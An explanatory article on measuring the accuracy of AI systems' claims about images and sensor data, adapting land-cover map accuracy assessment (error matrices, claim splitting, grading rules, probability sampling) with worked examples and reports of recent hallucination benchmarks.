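# Measuring the Accuracy of What AI Systems Say About Images and Sensor Data

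## Where accuracy assessment comes from and how it applies to AI claims

Many AI systems describe photographs, medical scans, videos or streams of instrument readings in words. One description can contain dozens of statements, for instance that a street scene contains two cars and that the nearer one is red. Some of these statements are wrong. Anyone who relies on them needs to know how many are wrong and which kinds, because a system that names colours well may count badly. Each checkable statement is a *claim*, and the image, recording or sensor record that the system received is the *input*.

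Specialists in remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from satellites and aircraft, have worked on a closely related problem for about fifty years. They make maps of land cover, which is what physically covers the ground, such as forest, crops, water or buildings. To check a map, they carry out an accuracy assessment. They pick a sample of places, use a more reliable method to find out what is there, and compare the answer with the map. This answer, called the *reference label*, is the best judgement available, but it can still be wrong.

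### Why an unchecked map is a hypothesis

A land-cover map starts as a set of satellite images. For every pixel, the satellite's sensor records how strongly the ground reflects light in several wavelength bands. Mapmakers line up images from different dates because changes in the signal over a year help distinguish kinds of vegetation. They also gather training data, which are examples of places whose cover they already know, usually because someone has judged it from more detailed imagery. A classification program then compares each pixel's record with the examples and assigns the pixel a class from the map's legend.

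*Global Land Cover Validation* (Strahler, Boschetti and colleagues, 2006) lists several sources of error in land-cover maps: cloud and haze that distort the signal, images that do not line up, and mistakes by the people who label the training examples. Pixels in the global maps of that time measured 500 to 1,000 metres across, so one pixel could cover a wood and several fields. The program still gives each pixel a single label, and the finished map does not show which labels are wrong. Strahler and colleagues therefore conclude that a land-cover map without proper validation remains an "untested hypothesis".

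Stehman and Foody (2019) point out in *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products* that a different set of training examples or a different program can yield a very different map of the same region, and that standard software makes any of these maps very easy to produce. Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2024) compared 11 public maps across eight countries in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* In each country, the 11 maps unanimously classified fewer than 0.5% of pixels as cropland, far below the share of land farmed there. In Rwanda, the maps all agreed on whether a pixel was cropland for only 15.8% of pixels. Different definitions of cropland may explain part of the disagreement, but a user who picked one map and trusted it because it looked right would have had no warning of it.

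AI has made this problem worse for maps themselves. In *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) warn that AI lets people generate maps faster than anyone validates them, and that producers may then market the maps on the basis that "it looks good". Readers may be tempted to trust a fluent description of a photograph in the same way, since it reads equally well whether or not it matches the photograph.

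### From spot checks to a protocol

The early checks were improvised. Stehman and Foody recount that in 1975 Bryan asked people with no experience of radar images to name the land cover at 32 objects in Melbourne, Florida, and reported only the proportion they got right. According to *Accuracy assessment and validation of remotely sensed and other spatial information*, "only a few brave scientists" in the 1970s asked how good a map from Landsat, the American series of Earth-observing satellites, was. In *State of the art of Landsat classification accuracy assessment*, Congalton and Mead (1980) complained that investigators usually assessed accuracy as an afterthought, with little regard for statistics, and that the field had no standard methods or terms.

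The error matrix, or confusion matrix, made accuracy assessment more systematic. It is a table that crosses the map's labels with the reference labels. Haralick and colleagues published such tables for crop types as early as 1970, but they became common only in the 1980s. By the 1990s, most maps from satellite images had to meet some minimum standard of accuracy. Researchers often cited 85% correct as the threshold for an acceptable map, though Strahler and colleagues consider that figure rather subjective and unsuited to many uses.

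An error matrix can be built from any set of checked places, however they were chosen. When Jensen and colleagues assessed a map of a South Carolina wetland in 1980, they collected field data along two lines that they had not placed at random. They reported a proper error matrix, but there was no way to tell from the data how far it held for the rest of the wetland. The remedy is a *probability sample*, in which every unit has a known chance above zero of being selected. Statistical theory then makes it possible to draw conclusions about the whole from the sample and to state how far chance could have moved the result. Survey statisticians had long known this, but it took hold in map assessment only in the 1990s. *Design and analysis for thematic map accuracy assessment* (Stehman and Czaplewski, 1998) gave the field its first full account of what a statistically rigorous assessment consists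 of.

Strahler and colleagues wrote formal guidance in 2006 for a working group of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their work. In *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014) gave recommendations for assessing maps of change, which the 2006 guidance had also covered, and added recommendations for estimating areas from the reference sample. In the current CEOS protocol, endorsed in November 2025, Tyukavina and colleagues advise mapmakers to reserve at least 30% of a project's total budget for assessment and to plan the assessment before they make the map.

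Practice has improved more slowly than the advice. Stehman and Foody counted four articles about both land cover and accuracy in the journal *Remote Sensing of Environment* from 1969 to 1988, and 331 from 2004 to 2018. But in a review they cite, Ye and colleagues found that only a third of 209 articles on one branch of accuracy assessment described how the sample was selected.

### Three parts and six criteria

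Stehman and Czaplewski divided an accuracy assessment into a sampling design, a response design and an analysis, and the same division applies to AI claims with little change.

The **sampling design** is the procedure for choosing which units to check. The units are usually pixels on a map, while in an audit of an AI system they are claims, which the auditor selects through the inputs that produced them.

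The **response design** specifies how to determine the reference label for each sampled unit and what counts as agreement with it. In *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, Stehman (2020) calls for reference labels that are more accurate than the map, assigned by people who don't know the map's answer. When the only evidence is the imagery used to make the map, the extra accuracy has to come from expert effort, which is practical because sampling leaves so few places to examine. Similarly, someone grading an AI system's claim about a photograph would decide what the photograph shows before learning what the system said.

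The **analysis** consists of the accuracy measures and the formulas that estimate them from the sample. The formulas must fit the sampling design. Even excellent analysis cannot produce a reliable estimate if the cases were sampled for convenience or the reference labels are guesses.

Two common substitutes fall outside this scheme. The first is testing the program on training data that its developers held back. Tyukavina and colleagues class this as an evaluation of the model, useful for tuning, and discourage using it to measure the map's accuracy even where the sampling would permit it. The held-back labels share any systematic errors in the training labels, so the map looks more accurate than it is. The second is the program's own measures of uncertainty, which they also do not accept because these measures show how repeatable the output is and involve no comparison with independent evidence.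 A language model's stated confidence in its claims should be treated the same way until someone has checked it.

Stehman and Foody also proposed six criteria for judging accuracy assessments of maps. The last column of the table shows them reworded for AI claims.

| Criterion | For a map | For AI claims |
|---|---|---|
| Map relevant | The error matrix reflects the real proportions of the classes in the region. | The error rates reflect the mix of inputs and claims that users actually meet. |
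| Statistically rigorous | Assessors use a probability sample, formulas that fit it, and standard errors or confidence intervals. | Auditors draw claims with known chances, weight them accordingly and report the margin of error. |
| Quality assured | Assessors monitor the reference labels, for example by having two interpreters label the same places blind. | Several graders mark some of the same claims independently, and the auditor reports how often they differ. |
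| Reliable | A new sample and new interpreters would give about the same result. | A new sample of claims and new graders would give about the same error rate. |
| Transparent | Assessors disclose problems such as cloud over a sampled place. | Auditors disclose unreadable inputs, disputed claims and anything they dropped. |
| Reproducible | The documentation allows someone else to repeat the work. | Auditors document the inputs, prompts, model version, outputs, labels and code. |

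The first criterion is easy to break without noticing. Stehman and Foody give the example of an error matrix in which changed and unchanged land each take up half the area, which would misrepresent a region where only 3 to 5% of the land has changed. An auditor of a system that reads chest scans would make the same mistake by testing it on a set of scans in which half showed a tumour, then publishing the raw error rate as the clinic's, when only one in a hundred of the clinic's patients had a tumour.

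### Reading an error matrix

Suppose an auditor draws 200 street photographs at random, asks an AI system whether each one shows a bicycle, and has careful graders assign the reference labels. The invented counts are as follows.

| | Reference: bicycle | Reference: no bicycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: bicycle | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| System: no bicycle | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| **Total** | 60 | 140 | 200 |

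The correct answers are the 40 and 130 on the diagonal. *Overall accuracy* is their share of the total, (40 + 130) / 200, or 85%. *Prevalence*, the share of photographs that really show a bicycle, is 60 / 200, or 30%.

The other measures concern one class at a time. *Precision* is the share of reported bicycles that are real, 40 / 50 = 80%. The remaining 20% are *commission errors*, where the system reported a bicycle but there was none. *Recall* is the share of real bicycles that the system reported, 40 / 60 = 67%. The 33% it missed are *omission errors*. Every mistake in the table counts twice, as a commission error for the reported class and as an omission error for the true class.

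In remote sensing precision goes by the name of *user's accuracy*, since a person who uses the map starts from its label and wonders whether the ground will match. Recall is *producer's accuracy*, because the maker of the map starts from the ground and wonders how much of it the map has captured. (Statisticians also use "precision" for the repeatability of an estimate, which is a different thing.)

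The imaginary system would just reach the old benchmark of 85%, although it misses a third of the bicycles. Real cases can be far more lopsided. Kerner and colleagues found that one of their 11 maps labelled every reference point for Mali as non-crop. Only about 2% of the points were cropland, so the map was 98% accurate despite a recall of zero for cropland.

Raw counts give the right percentages here because every photograph was equally likely to be selected. When some groups of units are more likely to be selected than others, the auditor has to weight the counts by group first. Stehman therefore recommends filling the cells of a map's matrix with shares of the mapped area.

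### True, supported and input-dependent claims

There is little doubt that a map's reference label should describe the condition of the ground. But an AI system's claim about an input can be right in more than one sense. It may be true of the world. It may be a *supported claim*, which the input bears out, whether or not the system used the input to reach it. It may also be an *input-dependent claim*, which the system would not have made if the relevant part of the input had been different or missing.

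A photograph shows a station clock with its hands at ten past ten, and an AI system says the time of the scene is ten past ten. If the clock had stopped and it was really three in the afternoon, the claim is false. The photograph still supports it, because a careful person with only the photograph would have given the same answer. Suppose also that the system learned from advertisements, which conventionally show clocks and watches at about ten past ten, and would have given this time wherever the hands stood. The claim is then false, supported and not input-dependent. If instead the clock was working and the time really was ten past ten, but the photograph is too blurred for anyone to read the dial, the same claim from the same system is true, unsupported and still not input-dependent.

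An auditor will pass the claim about the stopped clock if they grade it against the photograph, but fail it if they grade it against the station's records. Both methods are defensible, but their error rates measure different things, so an audit has to state which one it measured. Neither method would show that the system had ignored the clock. To find that out, someone has to move the clock's hands in the picture, or remove the clock, and ask the system again. A *grounding-faithfulness audit* measures both how often the input supports the claims and how often the claims depend on the input.

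Map assessment offers no way to check whether a claim depends on the image, because mapmakers have had little need for one. Strahler and colleagues mention that mapmakers sometimes supplement the satellite record with older maps of agriculture or night-time images of city lights. A pixel labelled correctly from such a source is still correct, because the map's user wants to know about the ground. But a doctor who gives an AI system a scan wants to know what the scan shows. A system that guesses the usual finding from the patient's age may be right in most cases, but it will fail in the unusual ones for which the doctor ordered the scan. In the extreme case, a system describes an image that nobody supplied, so none of its claims can depend on the image.

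### Where the analogy fails

A land-cover map gives every pixel one label from a fixed list. Tyukavina and colleagues say the classes on that list should be mutually exclusive and cover every case, with an "other" or "unknown" class if needed, so that validation is unambiguous. The bicycle audit meets these conditions because the auditor asked the system one closed question about each photograph. Many practical uses of AI on images and sensor data have this form, and the methods of map assessment apply to them almost unchanged.

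These measures apply less well to a system that describes a photograph in its own words, because the system chooses what to mention. Leaving out a bicycle is not the same as denying that there is one, so the second row of the bicycle table has no counterpart in free description. An auditor can still measure precision by collecting the claims the system made and checking them. Recall has no denominator until somebody lists what the description should have contained, and there is no natural limit to what could be listed from a street photograph, down to the paving stones and their shadows. The resulting recall holds only for the list the auditor chooses.

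A system can also look accurate by making only safe remarks (there is a road, it is daytime), which raises its precision but makes it less useful. Strahler and colleagues note that mapmakers can similarly raise user's accuracy for a class while lowering its producer's accuracy. But a pixel withheld from one class must be assigned to another, so the loss appears elsewhere in the error matrix, whereas a list of a system's claims doesn't show what the system left out.

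Free wording causes a different problem. "Animal", "dog" and "terrier" may all be correct for the same creature, so a grader whose reference sheet lists only "dog" needs a rule for the other two. Mapmakers face a milder version of this problem, since a wetland can also be a forest, and they handle it by writing clear rules for the few classes in their legend. Nobody can write such rules in advance for everything a language model might say. The output is also less stable than a published map. A system may describe the same photograph differently when a user rephrases or repeats the request, so an error rate applies to a particular model with a particular set of prompts and settings.

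None of this undermines probability sampling, which works for any population whose members an auditor can list or otherwise select with known probabilities. Pixels are already listed, but someone has to divide text into separate claims before sampling them, and two careful people may divide the same paragraph differently.

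## What counts as a claim and as an error

Two auditors can grade the same system correctly and still publish very different error rates because they counted different things. Before grading starts, an auditor has to decide which outputs the error rate will describe and how to divide them into units. The auditor also has to write down what counts as agreement with the reference label, or each grader will invent their own rules.

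### The population

A *population* is the whole collection of units that an error rate describes. On a map, it might be every pixel in a country. For an AI system, it could be everything the system told its users over some period, such as all the descriptions that an app for blind people produced in March. This population reflects real use, including blurred photographs and odd requests, but the error rate applies only to that month and those users. The main alternative is the system's answers to a fixed set of inputs and questions. Other auditors can test other systems on the same set, but the error rate applies only to that set unless somebody sampled its inputs from real use with known probabilities.

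Researchers often fill fixed test sets with hard cases on purpose. For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), Mickus, Savelli and colleagues collected *hallucinations*, the usual term in AI research for output that the input contradicts or does not support, from vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. They used two sources of questions. One was designed to provoke hallucinations, partly by asking about things that were not in the picture, and the other dealt with oddities such as three-legged cats. The error rate on such questions is a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary photographs.

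Mickus and colleagues also asked people to write hallucinations, because errors collected from models go out of date as new models replace old ones, and a random sample of answers contains few of the rarer kinds. The writers composed 400 answers, each with one deliberate mistake, and translation into three more languages brought the total to 1,600. The dataset also holds 18,400 answers from five models. To see whether the invented mistakes could stand in for real ones, they had ten models look for errors in both sets. The ten models' scores on the human-written answers tracked their scores on each of the five models' answers fairly well, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.92. Human-written samples can therefore help test an error detector, but they can't be used to estimate any system's error rate, because the writers decided how many errors to include.

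### Response, sentence or claim

Suppose that 3% of a system's claims are wrong, that errors occur independently, and that every response contains 20 claims. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54%, so about 46% of responses contain at least one error. If each response contained only five claims, about 14% would contain an error. Counting by response therefore penalises systems that write more, even when their claims are equally accurate.

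In practice, claims about the same image tend to be wrong together. If each response contains 20 claims and 3% of all claims are wrong, the share of responses with at least one error could be as low as 3%, if every claim in those responses is wrong, or as high as 60%, if no response has more than one error. An auditor who wants both rates therefore has to count wrong claims and faulty responses separately.

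Grading each sentence is a common compromise. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) contains about 104,000 sentences that people marked as correct or incorrect, most of them from image descriptions by ten models. A sentence counted as incorrect if any part of it misdescribed the image. Saito and colleagues also marked the faulty words, but they based their main results on sentences because people disagree more about exactly which words are wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, got 6.5% of its sentences wrong, compared with 26.6% for ShareGPT, a captioning model from 2023. GPT-5 wrote about 4.5 graded sentences per image and ShareGPT 8.8. If errors in different sentences were independent, about 26% of GPT-5's descriptions and 93% of ShareGPT's would contain an error, and part of that gap would come from ShareGPT's longer descriptions.

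Errors were most frequent in the second to fourth sentences and less frequent in the first and after the sixth. Saito and colleagues suggest that descriptions tend to open with an overview and end with general remarks, so the details that are easier to get wrong fall in the middle. An auditor who graded only the first sentence to save money would therefore underestimate the error rate. The mix of pictures also mattered, since most of the models made more errors on illustrations and images of text than on buildings and scenery.

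In remote sensing, Tyukavina and colleagues require assessors to judge agreement at the map's own unit, so if users receive a map of single pixels, assessors must compare single pixels. Some assessors instead compare the majority class in blocks of pixels, but those results "should not be used" for a pixel map. In a block of nine pixels, for example, the map and the reference labels might each show five pixels of forest and four of water, but in different places. The block counts as correct because the majority is forest in both, although as many as eight of its nine pixels may be wrong.

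An overall score for a description can hide errors in the same way. Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026) note in *VISEXMEM* that an image and its caption may match well overall while the caption gets a count or a spatial relation wrong. Text has no natural unit like the pixel, so the auditor has to choose one based on how people use the output. A doctor may act on a single finding in a report, which makes the claim the right unit. Someone choosing captions to train another model keeps or discards whole captions, and so needs to know how many contain an error. Auditors can still select whole responses for convenience, as long as graders judge each claim within them.

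### Splitting a description into claims

Here is an invented description of a photograph of a harbour:

> Two red fishing boats lie beside a stone quay. A man in a yellow jacket is mending a net on the nearer one. The sign behind him reads FRESH FISH, and it looks like early morning.

To split it, someone writes a separate claim for each thing that could be wrong while the rest was right. The first sentence yields five claims: there are fishing boats, there are two of them, they are red, they lie beside a quay, and the quay is stone. The second yields three: a man is on the nearer boat, he is wearing a yellow jacket, and he is mending a net. The splitter writes "the nearer boat" in place of "the nearer one", which means nothing on its own. The third sentence also yields three claims: there is a sign behind the man, the sign reads FRESH FISH, and it looks like early morning. The splitter keeps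 "looks like" because removing it would make the claim stronger than the one the system made.

Finally, the splitter compares the eleven claims with the original. It can use a rule from *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking: every name, number, date, place, qualifier and modifier must appear in some claim, and the splitter must not add or drop anything. *DecMetrics* (2025) automates part of this check by having a model estimate how well the claims together cover the original statement.

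Many different lists would pass these checks. The yellow jacket could be two claims, that the man is wearing a jacket and that it is yellow, since he might be wearing a blue one. Another careful splitter might divide the whole description into only five claims: the boats at the quay, the man in his jacket on the nearer boat, the net-mending, the sign and its wording, and the time of day. The table shows how each choice changes the error rate when the photograph actually contains three boats, and when it contains no man.

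| Unit | Three boats, all else right | No man, all else right |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven claims | 1 wrong (9%) | 4 wrong (36%) |
| Five claims | 1 wrong (20%) | 3 wrong (60%) |
| Three sentences | 1 wrong (33%) | 2 wrong (67%) |
| One response | 1 wrong (100%) | 1 wrong (100%) |

The imaginary man accounts for four errors in the finest split, because the claims about his jacket, his work and the sign "behind him" all depend on his existence. An auditor could reasonably count the invented man as one error and exclude the other three claims, which leaves one error in eight claims, or 13%. Either rule works if the auditor chooses it in advance and applies it to every system.

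Most large audits use a language model to split text into claims, which adds problems. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) cites earlier research in which accuracy scores for generated text changed with the splitting method. According to *The Warrant Gap*, a fixed template of who, what, when, where, why and how breaks short statements into fragments too vague to check. Text can also be split too little, leaving two facts in one claim, and *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that a model used to repair such bundled claims may create new ones.

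Roy and colleagues had a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, split 600 captions and image prompts into 8,735 claims, about 15 per text. Human annotators judged 93.35% of the claims reasonable as written, meaning clear, free of repetition and in no need of further splitting or merging. They would have changed roughly one claim in fifteen, which is tolerable when every system is evaluated with the same splitter but could matter when comparing audits that used different ones.

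A plain count also gives every claim the same weight, although a harbour master may care about the number of boats and not about the jacket. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* proposes measures that take importance into account. A simpler approach is to name the important kinds of claim beforehand and report their error rate separately.

### Which omissions count

Recall depends on which things the auditor lists. Mapmakers keep such a list finite by setting a *minimum mapping unit*, the smallest patch that a map is supposed to show. For example, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's definition of forest sets a minimum of half a hectare. That is about 5.6 pixels on a map with 30-metre pixels, so a patch of trees has to cover at least six pixels to count as forest. Leaving a clump of three tree pixels out of the forest class is therefore not an error.

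An auditor of street descriptions for blind pedestrians could similarly require a mention of every moving vehicle and of every obstacle on the pavement more than ten centimetres high. Leaving out a bollard would then count as an omission. The system could leave out a bottle top without penalty, and if it correctly mentioned one, the claim would count towards precision without affecting recall. Size is often the wrong threshold, because a spot a few millimetres across may be the most important thing in a scan. The threshold should depend on how much an omission would harm the user, and the people who prepare the reference labels must apply the same threshold.

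Neither Mickus and colleagues nor Saito and colleagues count omissions, so their rates cover only what the models chose to say.

### Rules for agreement

Hedged claims can be awkward to grade, such as "It looks like early morning" said of a photograph whose shadows show that it is noon. In their article, Mickus and colleagues say that annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations, because hedging is desirable. Their written instructions are more exact, telling annotators to leave the words "it looks like" unmarked but judge the claim that follows. An annotator who had read only the article might accept the remark about the morning, while one following the instructions would mark it as an error. The instructions give the safer rule, because otherwise a system could avoid every error by beginning each sentence with "possibly". An auditor who wants to give credit for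 expressing uncertainty can report hedged and unhedged claims separately. "I can't tell what time it is" makes no claim about the time, so it doesn't count as an error about it.

Some claims go beyond what the input could show. Mickus and colleagues treat these as errors. For example, they reject "This is a beach in Thailand" for an image of an ordinary tropical beach, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Saito and colleagues instead label a sentence "unknown" and leave it out of the results if it mentions a smell, or an object too small to recognise. Roy and colleagues also exclude claims that annotators could not judge, which made up about 2% of ratings. The choice can change the error rate a good deal. If 60 of 1,000 claims are wrong and another 50 are impossible to verify, the error rate is 11% if the auditor counts the 50 as errors and 6.3%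 if the auditor excludes them.

A photograph cannot show a smell, so a claim about one is unsupported and should count against the system. A grader may be unable to check a claim about a tiny object because of their eyesight or screen, so a "cannot judge" label is fair as long as the auditor publishes how often graders used it.

Graders also need a rule for which words count as correct. CHAIR, a measure from 2018, checked only whether the objects in a caption were in the picture, but even that requires deciding which words name the same object. A workable rule follows from the instructions Mickus and colleagues wrote for annotators, which also count an answer as wrong if it is more specific than the image allows. "Animal" is then correct for a dog, and "terrier" is correct only if the photograph shows the breed. Calling a van a bus is an error because a bus is a different kind of vehicle,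 not a broader category that includes vans. Graders need a list of accepted synonyms as well, which the auditor can build from a trial batch and then keep fixed.

Small counts should be exact, so "three people" is wrong if the picture shows two. For a crowd, the auditor might accept anything within 10% of the reference count. Vague quantities also need a limit. Mickus and colleagues used a model to help select examples, and their instructions to it treat "many people" as an error when only two are visible. Partly hidden objects cause more disputes than counting does, so the rules should specify whether a bumper at the edge of the frame counts as a car.

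Numeric readings need a tolerance. Similarly, Tyukavina and colleagues say that when a map's classes are right but slightly out of place, assessors must state whether they tolerate such shifts or count them as errors. For example, a photograph might show a pressure gauge with a mark every 0.2 bar and have a reference label of 6.3 bar. A careful person can read the needle to the nearest 0.1 bar, so the auditor accepts answers up to 0.1 bar from the label. Graders apply the rule as follows.

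| System's answer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 bar | Correct | It is 0.1 bar from the reference label. |
| 6.6 bar | Wrong | It is 0.3 bar away. |
| About 6 bar | Correct | The answer gives a whole number, and 6.3 rounds to 6. |
| 6.27 bar | Wrong | It is close enough, but nobody could read hundredths from this gauge. |
| 6.3 psi | Wrong | The unit is wrong, and 6.3 psi is only about 0.4 bar. |

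The gauge itself may be inaccurate by, say, 0.25 bar. This widens the tolerance if the audit is checking claims about the pressure in the pipe, but not if it is checking claims about what the gauge shows. A claim such as "the pressure is below the safety limit of 6.5 bar" needs its own grade, because an acceptable error of 0.1 bar can put a reading on the wrong side of the limit.

### Kinds of error

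Once graders have found the errors, they can sort them by type. Mickus and colleagues use four types, plus a category for errors that fit none of them.

| Kind | Meaning | Example from the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The thing is not in the image. | A man where there is none |
| Mischaracterization | The thing is there, but the description of it is wrong. | A blue boat described as red |
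| Misread text | The system misreads visible writing. | FRESH FISH for a sign that reads FRESH FRUIT |
| Miscounting | The number of visible things is wrong. | Two boats where there are three |

Under further rules for some borderline cases, quoting a sign that does not exist counts as invention, and copying the wrong number from a real sign counts as misread text, not miscounting. People still often confused invention with mischaracterization. For example, if a system mentions a bus in a street that contains only a van, it may have invented a bus or misdescribed the van.

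Saito and colleagues sort errors into eight types, including attribute, relation, location and direction errors, most of which Mickus and colleagues would call mischaracterization. Attributes such as colour and texture were the leading source of error for many of the models. Roy and colleagues sort every claim, right or wrong, into objects, attributes, actions, relations, counts and negations. Sorting the correct claims as well takes more work, but it is needed to calculate an error rate for each type, since ten miscounts could be ten out of 20 counts or ten out of 1,000.

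### Questions about things that are not there

Some researchers avoid most of these judgement calls by asking only about things that the image does not show. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 images in which the detail in question was missing or unreadable, such as a blurred name badge or a clock without hands, so any definite answer was an error. They asked three small open-weight models about each image in five increasingly forceful ways. For a badge, the mildest prompt asked whether the name was clearly visible, yes or no. The second politely asked the model to try to transcribe the name, and the fifth demanded the name immediately and "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Human graders counted invented details as errors and accepted refusals and appropriate uncertainty.

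All three models made more errors with the second prompt than with the first. After that, each model's error rate fell at least once as the prompts became more forceful. Hong and colleagues suggest that harsh wording can trigger a model's tendency to refuse. The initial increase is harder to attribute to tone, because the first prompt asks a yes-or-no question and the second asks for a transcription. The sample answers include a real case similar to the stopped clock, in which a model asked for the time on an unreadable clock answered ten past ten and remarked that advertisements often use that time.

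In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 800 images and nine open models. Each new image lacked an object that a viewer would expect in the scene, such as a speaker's microphone. Between the mildest and most forceful prompts, the error rate rose from 23% to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 21% to 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 39% to 64% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. InternVL2.5-8B's rate stayed between 14% and 15% throughout. These rates apply only to questions about absent or unreadable things. If one in fifty of a user's questions were of this kind, a 42% error rate on them would add less than one percentage point to the overall rate.

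Here too, the prompts differed in more than tone. The two most forceful prompts about missing objects told the model to answer "present" when in doubt, so a model could be marked wrong for following the instruction. An automated check found that only 717 of the 800 images clearly met the design, and the reported rates include the other 83. If a clock meant to be unreadable was legible, a correct reading counted as an error.

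Jiang and colleagues graded the answers in two ways. Their written rules counted any stated time or invented name as an error, but not reading out a visible word such as POLICE. The answer "present/absent" counted as an error because it included "present". In the second method, a language model that did not see the images scored each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for an elaborate invention. A hedged guess such as "maybe it says John" scored 3, and scores of 3 or more counted as hallucinations. InternVL2.5-8B averaged 1.13, so at most 6.5% of its answers can have been hallucinations by this standard, because each hallucination scores at least 2 points above the minimum of 1. The rate for the same answers under the written rules was 14%, more than twice as high. The exact gap is uncertain because the article also gives 3.42% as this model's average under the written rules.

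## Choosing which claims to check

If a careful grader needs three minutes per claim, checking 100,000 claims takes 5,000 hours and checking 1,000 takes 50, so most audits have to rely on a sample. Whether the sample's error rate also holds for the other 99,000 claims depends on how the auditor picked the 1,000.

### Known chances of selection

A claim's *inclusion probability* is its chance of ending up in the sample. If an auditor draws 1,000 of 100,000 claims by lottery, every claim has an inclusion probability of 1%. In a probability sample, this chance is above zero for every claim in the population, and the auditor knows its value for every claim in the sample. As Stehman and Foody point out, the chances don't have to be equal.

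These conditions let the auditor work back from the sample to the population. A sampled claim that had a 1% chance of selection stands for 100 claims, and one that had a 10% chance stands for ten. In symbols, with N claims in the population, the estimated share of correct claims is

(1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

where the sum runs over the sampled claims, yᵢ is 1 if claim i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and πᵢ is its inclusion probability. Any one sample may give too high or too low a figure, but over many repeated draws the estimates average out to the true share. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*. An auditor who doesn't know πᵢ cannot do this calculation, and if some claims had no chance of selection, nothing in the sample stands for them.

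Hand-picked or convenient examples are a poor basis for measuring accuracy because they can leave some claims with no chance of being checked. Tyukavina and colleagues describe mapmakers who check only places near roads, so that land further away has an inclusion probability of zero. Similarly, an AI system would look worse than it is if an auditor used only errors that customers reported, and better than it is if the auditor used only examples from a product demonstration.

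A larger sample doesn't correct the error caused by leaving out some kinds of claims. Suppose that 80% of a system's claims concern daylight photographs and 3% of those are wrong, while the other 20% concern night photographs and 15% of those are wrong. The true error rate is 5.4%. An auditor who grades only claims about daylight photographs, because they are easier to label, will get about 3%, and checking more of them will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. The auditor could still publish the 3% as the error rate for claims about daylight photographs. Tyukavina and colleagues allow narrowing the population in this way but consider it less satisfactory.

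Changes made after the draw can also undermine a probability sample. A grader might find one scan hard to read and take the next one instead, which raises the chances of legible scans by an unknown amount. Some mapmakers discard sampled places that lie close together because they think neighbouring places are not independent enough. Stehman and Foody point out that this makes the inclusion probabilities very complicated, and that the standard estimates are unbiased even when sampled places are close together. So an auditor has no reason to discard a claim because the sample includes another claim about the same image. Stehman and Foody also suggest registering the sampled locations publicly before collecting reference labels, so that others can see whether anyone moved or dropped any. An auditor of AI claims could likewise publish the list of sampled claims before grading starts.

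### Four sampling designs

In *simple random sampling*, the auditor draws claims at random from the whole list, giving each the same chance of selection. The analysis is simple, and the auditor can enlarge the sample later by drawing more claims. But the sample will contain few claims of any rare kind.

In *systematic sampling*, the auditor picks a random starting point and then takes, for example, every hundredth claim. This spreads the sample evenly over the list, which usually makes the estimate more precise, although its margin of error can only be approximated. The method does badly if errors follow a cycle that matches the sampling interval. Tyukavina and colleagues expect this to be very rare on maps, but it is more likely with instrument logs. An auditor who takes every 24th reading from an hourly log gets the same hour every day and may miss all the mistakes the system makes at night.

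In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the population into groups, or *strata*, and draws a separate sample from each. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend stratified random sampling as a good general-purpose design.

In *cluster sampling*, the auditor draws groups of claims, such as all the claims about one image, and can then check every claim in each chosen group or a random few.

Stehman and Foody advise assessors to "stratify for objectives, cluster for costs". Stratifying ensures enough checks on each class or region the assessment must report on. Clustering saves money when units are expensive to reach. An assessment of the 1992 national land-cover map of the United States required printed aerial photographs, so the assessors grouped the sampled pixels on a limited number of them. Later assessments used free online imagery and dropped the clusters but kept the strata. For AI claims,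 clustering likewise makes little difference when the inputs are snapshots, which a grader can take in at a glance, but it can save a lot of time when each input is an hour of video.

Assessors often use strata so that they can sample more than a proportional share of the rare classes, and they correct for this afterwards with weights. Stehman and Foody call it a myth that a sample must contain each class in the same proportion as the population, though many people believe it.

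### A worked example

Suppose a system makes 100,000 claims in a month. Of these, 70% are about which objects are present, 20% are about attributes such as colour, 8% are counts or transcriptions of text, and 2% are hazard warnings. The auditor draws 250 claims at random from each group, and graders find the following.

| Group | Claims in population | Share (W) | Checked (n) | Correct | Precision (p) | Claims that each check stands for |
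|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 70,000 | 0.70 | 250 | 240 | 96% | 280 |
| Attributes | 20,000 | 0.20 | 250 | 225 | 90% | 80 |
| Counts and text | 8,000 | 0.08 | 250 | 200 | 80% | 32 |
| Hazards | 2,000 | 0.02 | 250 | 150 | 60% | 8 |

The graders passed 815 of the 1,000 claims, or 81.5%. This figure is far too low for the system as a whole, because hazards make up a quarter of the sample but only 2% of the population. The auditor has to weight each group's precision by its share of the population:

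p = Σ Wₕpₕ = (0.70 × 0.96) + (0.20 × 0.90) + (0.08 × 0.80) + (0.02 × 0.60) = 0.928

Here h stands for each group in turn. The last column of the table gives the same result: 240 × 280 + 225 × 80 + 200 × 32 + 150 × 8 = 92,800 correct claims out of 100,000, or 92.8%.

The *standard error* measures how much such an estimate typically varies from one sample to another. For a stratified sample it is

SE = √( Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

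which comes to 0.0097 here. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, about 1.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 90.9% to 94.7%.

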